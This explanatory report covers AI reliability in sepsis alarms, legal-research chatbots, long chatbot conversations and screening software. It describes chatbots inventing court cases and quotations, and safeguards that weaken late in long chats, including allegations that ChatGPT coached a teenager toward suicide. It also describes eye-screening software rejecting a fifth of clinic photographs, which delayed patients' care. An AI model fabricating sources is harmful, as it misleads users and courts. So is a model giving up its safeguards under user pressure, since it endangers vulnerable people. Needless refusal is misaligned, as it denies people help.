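An accurate alarm helps patients only if doctors respond to it and treat them sooner. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, describes a study of another alarm, TREWS, at five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. This is encouraging, but the study did not assign response times at random. Doctors may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise, or on wards with more staff.

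Epic has pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated its alarm with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Hospitals that introduce an alarm often improve sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so this association cannot show how much of the reduction came from the alarm.

Randomised trials avoid that problem. In one from 2022, cited in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study, a warning system for emergency department staff and pharmacists led to earlier antibiotics. This is direct evidence that an alarm can speed up treatment, but earlier antibiotics alone do not show that it saves lives.

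The harm a bad alarm does to patients is hard to measure. The 2021 study counted missed cases and false alerts, but it did not show that any patient was harmed because a doctor relied on the alarm when it stayed silent or was busy with a false alert. Pew Charitable Trusts notes that no central reporting is required when faulty AI keeps a patient from getting appropriate care.

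## Chatbots used for legal research

Epic built its sepsis alarm for one task, using particular kinds of patient data, whereas a general-purpose chatbot will attempt almost any question. Its answers are equally fluent whether or not it has good information. Lawyers and people who represent themselves in court use chatbots to find earlier decisions that support their arguments, but the chatbots sometimes cite decisions that no court made.

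### How a chatbot invents a case

The language model behind a chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. US case citations follow a rigid pattern: the parties' names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, the court and the year. A famous case appears thousands of times in the model's training data, so the most likely continuation is usually correct. When the data contains few or no cases on an obscure point, the model can still produce names and numbers that fit the pattern, and prediction alone does not check whether the case exists.

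The result can be partly real. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". That volume and page exist, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The first famous incident was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers had a limited research subscription and used ChatGPT to look for federal precedents. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that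 the lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after others raised the problem.

### What a search tool changes

Many legal tools first search a database of real documents, then have the model write an answer from the passages they find. Developers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*. This method makes invented cases rarer because the model can copy a real citation. But the search may miss the best case, and the model may misdescribe a case or use one that a higher court has overturned.

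A chatbot may also find the wrong version of the law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a 2014 Thai case in which a woman claimed her dead sister's lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court refused because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added them in 2015, so a model that reads the current text cites the right section but gives the wrong answer for this case. Across a large set of such questions, reading the current text of an amended section lowered the scores of 13 models by an average of 0.25 points out of 10. The average drop was 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed and zero where only the wording had changed. The problem matters less for disputes about recent events.

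Legal publishers once claimed that adding search to chatbots would stop them from hallucinating. LexisNexis, for example, promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University (2024) tested that kind of claim on tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They registered their plan in advance, asked the tools more than 200 legal questions, including some based on false premises, and graded the answers by hand. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, less often than the general-purpose model GPT-4.

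The study, published in a journal in 2025, counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the percentages do not measure how often the tools invented cases. Many of the questions were deliberately difficult, so ordinary use may produce fewer errors. The tools have also changed since the study.

Courts still see errors from AI legal research tools. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology providers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which someone took statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

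### A tool with no stated boundary

A carmaker can list the roads and weather its driving system was designed for, but it would be hard to write a similar list for a chatbot's legal answers. Their accuracy depends on how often the relevant law appeared in the training data, whether the model ran a search, and what the search covered. Users usually cannot see how often the law appeared in the training data, and they may be wrong about whether the model searched or what the search covered. Answers may also get worse over a long conversation.

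A model that is good at one country's law can be useless at another's. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that without a search tool, only five open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) recalled any Thai law. A search tool improved the scores of 27 of the 33 models on their leaderboard but lowered the scores of the other six.

Lawyers can also be wrong about which tool they are using. Outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities had appeared in eight court filings. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* recounts that the lawyer who used the AI tool said she had believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. She was mistaken, though her level of trust might have been appropriate for the tool she thought she was using.

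### Newer models

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

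Much stronger models have appeared since. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues had models answer from memory, Gemini 4 Carbon invented only 3 of 3,995 citations (less than 0.1%), while weaker models invented 11% or more. The test covered statutes, whose numbered sections are probably harder to invent by accident than case names, but UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a similar improvement for scientific papers.

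Chatbots still make other errors in legal research. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.58% on *Legal Research Bench*, a Vals AI test of US legal research, when partly correct answers earned credit. It scored only 55.29% when an answer had to pass every check. The answers that failed usually missed only one or two required points. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points that their client did not need to give up.

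In a 2025 test of 200 legal research questions, every AI system outscored the lawyers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The test allowed no follow-up questions, and the three biggest AI legal research platforms did not take part (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025). Still, the result suggests that avoiding AI will not necessarily make a lawyer's brief more accurate.

### A brief with 20 citations

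Even a low error rate per citation can spoil many briefs. If each citation is false with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false one is

1 − (1 − e)^20

Suppose a lawyer checks five of the 20 citations. If all five are good, the lawyer files the brief. If any is false, the lawyer checks and corrects the rest.

| Error rate per citation | Briefs with a false citation | Spot checks that find nothing | Briefs filed with a false citation |
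|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | 33% | 32% |
| 2% | 33% | 90% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 99.5% | 1.5% |

At a 2% error rate, the spot check finds nothing wrong nine times in ten, so it rarely prompts the lawyer to look further. Cutting the error rate tenfold, from 20% to 2%, therefore reduces the share of filed briefs that are faulty only from 32% to 24%, although each faulty brief contains fewer false citations. If lawyers used the better tool for just over a third more briefs, the number of faulty ones would not fall. If they stopped spot-checking because the tool seemed so good, 33% of their briefs would be faulty, slightly more than with the 20% error rate and the spot check. At a 0.1% error rate, the share of faulty briefs would be lower even without the spot check.

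In practice, errors probably cluster on obscure points of law, so fewer briefs would contain errors, but those briefs would contain more of them. A lawyer who has time to check only five citations should therefore choose the least familiar cases. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document. If errors were independent, a 2% error rate would put at least one error in 55% of briefs with 40 citations instead of 20.

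Checking that every cited case exists is easy. CourtListener, a free database run by the Free Law Project, lets developers check all the citations in a brief at once against more than 18 million. But a brief can also misdescribe or misquote a real case, and somebody has to read the case to catch those errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

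AI can do some of the work of checking legal briefs for errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from briefs filed before 2022 and had models look for them using search tools. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Real briefs probably contain fewer errors than these excerpts, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings. Gaps in free databases caused some of the false alarms in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds of the correct citations that a look-up in CourtListener, a free database, did not find.

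### What the court records show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material, normally including only those in which the court found or implied that someone relied on it. The database held about 712 cases at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

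Vaquill analysed the 1,492 US entries that the database held on 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts named the AI tool in only 117 of the lawyers' cases. About half of those involved ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 involved products sold to lawyers.

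National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience who resigned in March 2026 after filing an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases of AI hallucination in Britain. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a £16 million High Court dispute included an argument based on an invented ruling.

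These totals are not error rates. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* calculates that there was about one documented US incident for every 41,000 cases filed since January 2023, but many of those cases involved no AI, and nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The penalties vary widely, as three rulings from 2026 show:

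- In March, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations in a lawsuit over a fireworks show. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* quotes the judges' rule that filings should contain no citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".
- In May, a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. A law clerk had spotted fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.
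- In June, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the errors.

The largest US penalty Vaquill found involving a lawyer was about $110,000, in an Oregon case. Clients can also lose their cases. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York court entered judgment against a party because its lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings.

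### Whether better models made lawyers careless

In April 2026, Charlotin explained the rise in cases by saying that "AI is just too good — but not perfect", as KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports. The spot-check example shows how that could happen, but there is little evidence that it did, because nobody seems to have measured how often lawyers checked citations in 2023 and how often they do now. Liu and colleagues report a different explanation: lawyers who failed to check have told courts that they lacked time. The Louisiana lawyer had just learned that the chatbot invented quotations, so a long run of good results can't explain why he trusted it.

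The timing only partly fits the claim. The rate of false citations fell twentyfold between GPT-3.5 and the best GPT-4o model, and cases involving US lawyers then rose fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. But the free models did not keep improving over that period, since GPT-5.1 produced false citations about five times as often as the best GPT-4o model.

Three other changes could also have raised the count:

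- More lawyers use AI. A survey that Hicks cites found that 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. This increase alone is far too small to explain a fifteenfold rise, but each person may also have used AI for many more filings. Science offers a parallel. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimates that papers posted or published in 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references, with more of them in fields that took up AI quickly.
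- Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* even calls reviewing an opponent's citations a professional obligation. Someone would probably notice a false citation today that would have passed unnoticed in 2023.
- Charlotin began the database only in April 2025 and relies partly on referrals. He is more likely to hear of a new decision than of one from 2024.

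The database lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. This decline suggests that greater carelessness does not always outweigh better models. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to improved models and tools. If that is correct, legal research is past the peak in the harm model, where further gains in accuracy reduce harm.

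Late reporting may account for part of the fall. If the quarterly counts use decision dates, 944 cases date from before 2026, but the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found about a quarter of the earlier cases later. If he is still missing a quarter of the third-quarter cases, the true figure is about 500, and there has been no fall. He had almost eight weeks to catch up on that quarter, so the missing share is probably smaller.

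Errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. On this evidence, wider use, detection and reporting could explain much of the rise, even if lawyers check as carefully as before. Experiments, such as one with management consultants, can test more directly how AI use affects checking.

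### Rules, and whether they work

Under most rules, lawyers who use AI remain responsible for everything they file. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) adds that managers must set clear policies on AI, and that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. One southern US state is changing its court rules so that filings must include verification that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The federal appeals court in New Orleans considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it.

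Some courts require lawyers to label work that AI helped to produce. Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, told KIOS that such labels will soon be useless because AI is becoming part of almost all legal software, so every document would carry one. Legal tech vendors have become more careful about what they promise. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin found that most of the vendors he tracked had overclaimed about hallucinations and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly.

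There is little evidence that any of these measures works. No study appears to have compared courts that have such rules with courts that don't. Cases multiplied during 2025 even though judges were already fining lawyers, and in February of that year one judge wrote that lighter sanctions had failed to deter. The apparent fall in cases in 2026 coincided with both higher penalties and better models.

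Fines alone give a hurried lawyer little reason to check. In the example of the lawyer whose tool has a 2% error rate and whose spot check found nothing, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the other 15 citations is false. Vaquill's figures show a payment in 27% of US lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000. If courts catch and write about one such brief in ten, the expected payment is about $21. Reading the other 15 cases for ten minutes each would take two and a half hours. Suspension or a ruined reputation would hurt the lawyer far more than a fine, but much of the harm falls on clients, opponents and courts.

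Making citations free to check is an alternative to heavier fines. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers courts across the country, and a tribunal there remarked that a simple search is enough to find out whether a case exists. Yet in June 2026 Charlotin's database listed 173 cases from Canada and 1,116 from the United States, or about 4.2 and 3.3 per million people. Differences in how often people go to court and how fully Charlotin covers each country could hide a benefit from free access, but it has not stopped people from citing cases without checking them.

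## Chatbot safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot can invent a court case in its first reply, but other failures tend to appear only in long conversations. These failures can affect the safeguards that developers build for people in distress.

### Why length matters

Each time a user writes to a chatbot, the software sends the language model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies, because the model keeps no memory between messages. If a message and its reply average 300 words together, the model has to process about 30,000 words by the hundredth turn. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary, which developers call *compaction*.

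In a long conversation, an early sign of distress becomes a few words among thousands. The model also bases each new reply partly on its earlier ones. If it has agreed with a user's mistaken or despairing idea forty times, agreeing again may be the most likely continuation.

Developers train models on example conversations to refuse some requests and suggest sources of help, but much of this work has concentrated on short exchanges. *TurnWise* (2026) attributes the weak results of some open models over several turns to their developers' limited focus on such conversations. A long conversation is thus a kind of distribution shift, which the user and the chatbot create together one message at a time, with no visible sign that conditions have changed.

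### OpenAI's statement and the Raine case

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) states that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. A user who brings up suicide early in a chat may get a hotline number, as OpenAI intends, yet much later in the same chat ChatGPT could give a reply that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how many messages it had in mind. The Patriot project office's warning to crews about "very long" run times was similarly vague.

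On the same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that spring. They allege that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide and isolated him from the people close to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's statement mentioned recent cases of people in acute crisis, but did not name Adam Raine or attribute any death to the weakness it described.

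OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal (2025), its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that people around him had ignored his repeated attempts to reach out. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was finding fault with everyone else, including Raine, whom it accused of breaking its terms of use. OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

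The 100 referrals suggest that the safeguard often worked, but this does not settle the dispute, because the parents' case is about replies in which they say it failed. Partial degradation is dangerous because a safeguard that usually works can still fail when it matters most. If long conversations weakened the safeguard, most referrals should come early in them and most of the disputed replies late. The transcripts could show whether this happened, but no court has yet made a finding on it.

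The Raines' case is now one of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI that a San Francisco judge coordinated on 30 January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There appears to be no trial date and no ruling on whether OpenAI is liable.

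*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the proceeding, and separate suits by eight state attorneys general, all filed on 14 October 2026. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The coordinated claims concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

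### Tasks revealed bit by bit

Researchers can study some effects of conversation using ordinary tasks, without involving anyone in distress. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, solving school mathematics problems and summarising documents. They split each instruction into pieces and had a second AI model play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models from eight families in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

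In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. The answer is five hours, because 8 melt each hour and he gains only 12. In the split version, the user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers too early will give three hours and then have to abandon its own answer.

Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces over a conversation. Scores fell by an average of 39% relative to those on the full instruction. To check whether splitting the text had lost information, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. Scores then stayed at about 95% of the original, so most of the drop came from the conversation rather than the rewording.

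Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate lost ability from inconsistency. They defined *aptitude* as a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) and *unreliability* as the gap between that score and the 10th percentile. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. On average, a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction differed by 50 points.

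This split depends partly on the definitions. Four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers, and a model that succeeds in just two of ten runs normally gets the maximum aptitude score. If a model dropped from nine successes in ten to five, its measured aptitude would stay the same while its measured unreliability rose sharply. Users still experience real inconsistency, since the same model with the same facts can succeed one time and fail the next.

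The researchers traced the failures to the models answering before they had all the facts, then relying too heavily on those early answers. The models also wrote long replies full of assumptions and neglected what the user had said in the middle of the conversation. Removing randomness from the models' word choice helped little. Repeating all the user's information in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59 to 77, still well short of the 93 it scored with full instructions.

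The drop appeared in conversations of only two turns, so users cannot avoid it just by keeping conversations short. Conversations this short also do not directly test the decline OpenAI described, in which safety training becomes less effective over many messages. The two problems may share a cause, because in both a model has to depart from what it has already written.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

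Several tests from 2026 suggest that the gap has narrowed for the strongest models on some tasks. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested models by presenting possible answers over several turns instead of all at once. Accuracy fell by 29.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 16.8 for GPT-4o, but 2.3 for the newer GPT-5.2.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether AI assistants still use the right evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 did so in 76 of 100 cases at all three stages tested, including after compaction, which replaces the full record with a shorter summary. The open models declined more. One small model recovered substantially after compaction, so a summary can sometimes work better than the full record.

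*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, and scored the replies from 0 to 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5, the newer model, still scored higher on later questions, but its score dropped about twice as far. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, which would explain part of both drops.

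*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) repeated Laban and colleagues' comparison with 750 questions that require combining several facts. It found the gap was still widespread, although for some models much of the loss came from the rewording alone. All these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may do better.

*Stop Listening to Me!* found that models stuck to a correct answer more reliably than they kept declining to answer, which may be the most relevant finding for safeguards. Even the largest open-weight models gave in when a simulated user kept suggesting wrong answers. Declining to choose a medical answer is different from refusing a dangerous request, but a safeguard also has to hold when a user keeps asking.

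### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes testing models on conversations that are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models. These tests show whether a new model will continue a bad pattern or break it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, and that an update had cut substandard replies about self-harm and suicide by 65%. The 95% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts replies or conversations. If one reply in twenty were unsafe, a conversation with 40 replies would contain two unsafe ones on average. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so any such score depends on who rates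 the replies.

By August 2026 OpenAI was using simulated users who react to what the model writes and try to draw out bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of replies about self-harm that complied with its policies:

| Model | Simulated long conversations | Fixed conversations, last reply only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% | 87.5% |
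| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% | 93.4% |

The June update was a large improvement, but the next model lost about half of the gain. The rate of unsafe replies in simulated conversations tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, while results on the older fixed test barely changed. OpenAI chose very difficult conversations, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The company acknowledged the decline but saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users. That is reassuring, although OpenAI had warned in its GPT-5.1 document that such trials have wide margins of error because bad replies are rare.

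OpenAI has also changed the information the model receives from earlier conversations. Starting a new chat clears the long transcript, much as a restart cleared the Patriot's clock error, but it also removes any earlier sign that the user is in danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry such signs from one chat to another for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. Within single long conversations, OpenAI's updates improved them by 50%. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting scores, since a rise from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%.

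Other measures have less published evidence behind them:

- *Routing.* In OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company announced that it would send some conversations that show acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. OpenAI's tests found that such models follow safety rules more consistently. But the two reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' experiment got as lost as the others, so reasoning alone may not solve the problem of length.
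- *Break reminders.* ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. This may help the user, but a user who returns to the same chat also returns to the same long transcript. OpenAI has published no results on whether the reminders change what people do.
- *Age checks.* OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes may be under 18, and parents who link their accounts can get an alert if it detects acute distress. Under the teenage rules, GPT-5.6 Sol gave compliant replies in 98.7% of difficult self-harm tests. That figure measures how the model treats teenagers, and a teenager whom the system takes for an adult would not get the same protection.

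### Whether the heaviest users are the most exposed

People who use a chatbot more see more replies, so they would see more unsafe ones even if the safeguards never weakened. If the safeguards do weaken with length, the way people spread their use also matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an unsafe reply is a at the first turn, 2a at the second, and so on. The expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation of n turns is then

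a + 2a + … + na = a · n(n + 1)/2

Twenty conversations of 10 turns give 1,100a, while one conversation of 200 turns gives 20,100a, about 18 times as many for the same number of turns. A heavy user who asks for fifty recipes a day in separate chats never has a conversation long enough for safeguards to weaken.

People in distress may well have longer conversations than others, in which case the safeguards would be weakest for those who need them most. But long conversations can also lead to distress, so it is hard to establish which causes which. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that a partly overlapping 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It did not break down either figure by conversation length.

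Total use can also be a poor warning sign. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, are among those who sued OpenAI in October. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they say he used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, and that the conversations they blame began in January 2026. If these allegations are right, a rule based on years of heavy use would have missed him.

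### The risk of ending a conversation

The Raines' complaint implies that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations. Doing so would prevent further unsafe replies in that chat, but a person in crisis might take it as a rejection or have nobody else to talk to at that hour. They might also open a new chat or switch to another chatbot that has no information about the danger. OpenAI's published example of a good reply to a frightened user instead suggests professional help and a crisis line, then invites the user to keep talking.

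Detection errors make ending conversations even riskier. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal intent, that is about 1.35 million people a week. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 9 million by mistake. Showing a hotline number to 9 million people who do not need it does little harm. Ending their conversations would do much more harm and might teach people to hide their distress.

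A less drastic option than ending contact is to move the person to a new conversation that starts with a safety summary. The summary would inform the model's replies about the danger without including hundreds of its earlier ones. The software could also bring in another person. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify when they may need support. This depends on the user having someone to name and agreeing in advance. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

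No published trial appears to have compared how people fare when a chatbot ends a conversation and when it keeps talking. Such a trial would be hard to run ethically. Researchers could more safely compare ways of handing people over to human help and count how many accept it.

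## Systems that refuse or stop when conditions are exceeded

Ending a conversation stops a chatbot from giving more unsafe replies, but it can leave the user with nobody to talk to. Other systems that stop have similar drawbacks. Google's eye-screening program refuses poor photographs, and Waymo's driverless taxis wait for advice when their software is unsure. Both fail obviously, as Bainbridge recommended, but what happened after they refused or stopped caused problems.

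### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors do not catch the damage early. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply.

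Google's program could grade a photograph in less than ten minutes, and its accuracy in the laboratory was above 90%. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use it in 11 clinics and interviewed them. The fieldwork lasted eight months and covered two provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

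Google had trained the program on high-quality retinal pictures and set it to reject any that fell below a quality threshold. In the clinics, it rejected more than a fifth of the pictures nurses took. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. A retinal camera takes pictures through the pupil, which narrows in bright light, so the pictures are dimmer when nurses can't darken the room.

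Patients whose pictures the program rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that concern about what patients might lose in time, money and travel influenced how clinics used the program. Nurses were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected picture showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 am and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

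Beede and colleagues studied how the program fitted into clinic work, so their findings do not show whether patients came to harm. The nurses may have been wrong about some of the rejected pictures. The program also helped when it worked, and Beede said that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with it.

Even with so many refusals, the program could have saved specialists a lot of reading. Screening 60% of 4.5 million patients means 2.7 million people a year, or 13,500 for each specialist. If the program refused a fifth of them, each specialist would have 2,700 left. But specialists would have to see those 2,700 in person, which takes longer than reading a photograph, and many patients would have to travel. Under the old arrangement, specialists read slightly dark pictures like any others. Sending them the rejected pictures that a human could still read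 would have been a less disruptive fallback.

In a later trial in Thailand, the program detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and raised false alarms about as rarely as they did. A commentary on the trial, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, accepts that the program is robust but lists important questions the trial left open, including whether patients follow referral advice more often when they get it on the spot and whether software judges unreadable images more objectively than people do.

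Refusals remain common where conditions are poor. The Hospitalist reports a US study of AI eye screening in which 42.5% of photographs taken in primary care were unreadable. Screening worked better in eye clinics. The study's leader, Madelyn Class, noted that the clinics had trained photographers, while the primary care sites relied on medical assistants. In the trial that led US regulators to authorise another program, IDx-DR, staff gave patients drops to widen their pupils if the first pictures failed. The software could then grade 96.1% of participants. Drops take time and temporarily blur the patient's vision, but they are much less of a burden than a second appointment.

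Google Research now describes patients getting a diagnosis in as little as two minutes, but that applies only to pictures the software accepts. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* summarises an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in England, which found that software could cost-effectively replace the first human reader. People would still check every picture in which the software found disease, along with a random 10% of the rest. The random check can reveal errors that the software makes with high confidence and would never refer to a person.

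### Coverage and selective risk

Abstention can be described with two numbers. Suppose that for each input x a program produces an answer and a confidence score g(x), and that it gives the answer only if the score reaches a threshold τ. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those it accepts:

coverage(τ) = P(g(x) ≥ τ)

selective risk(τ) = P(answer is wrong | g(x) ≥ τ)

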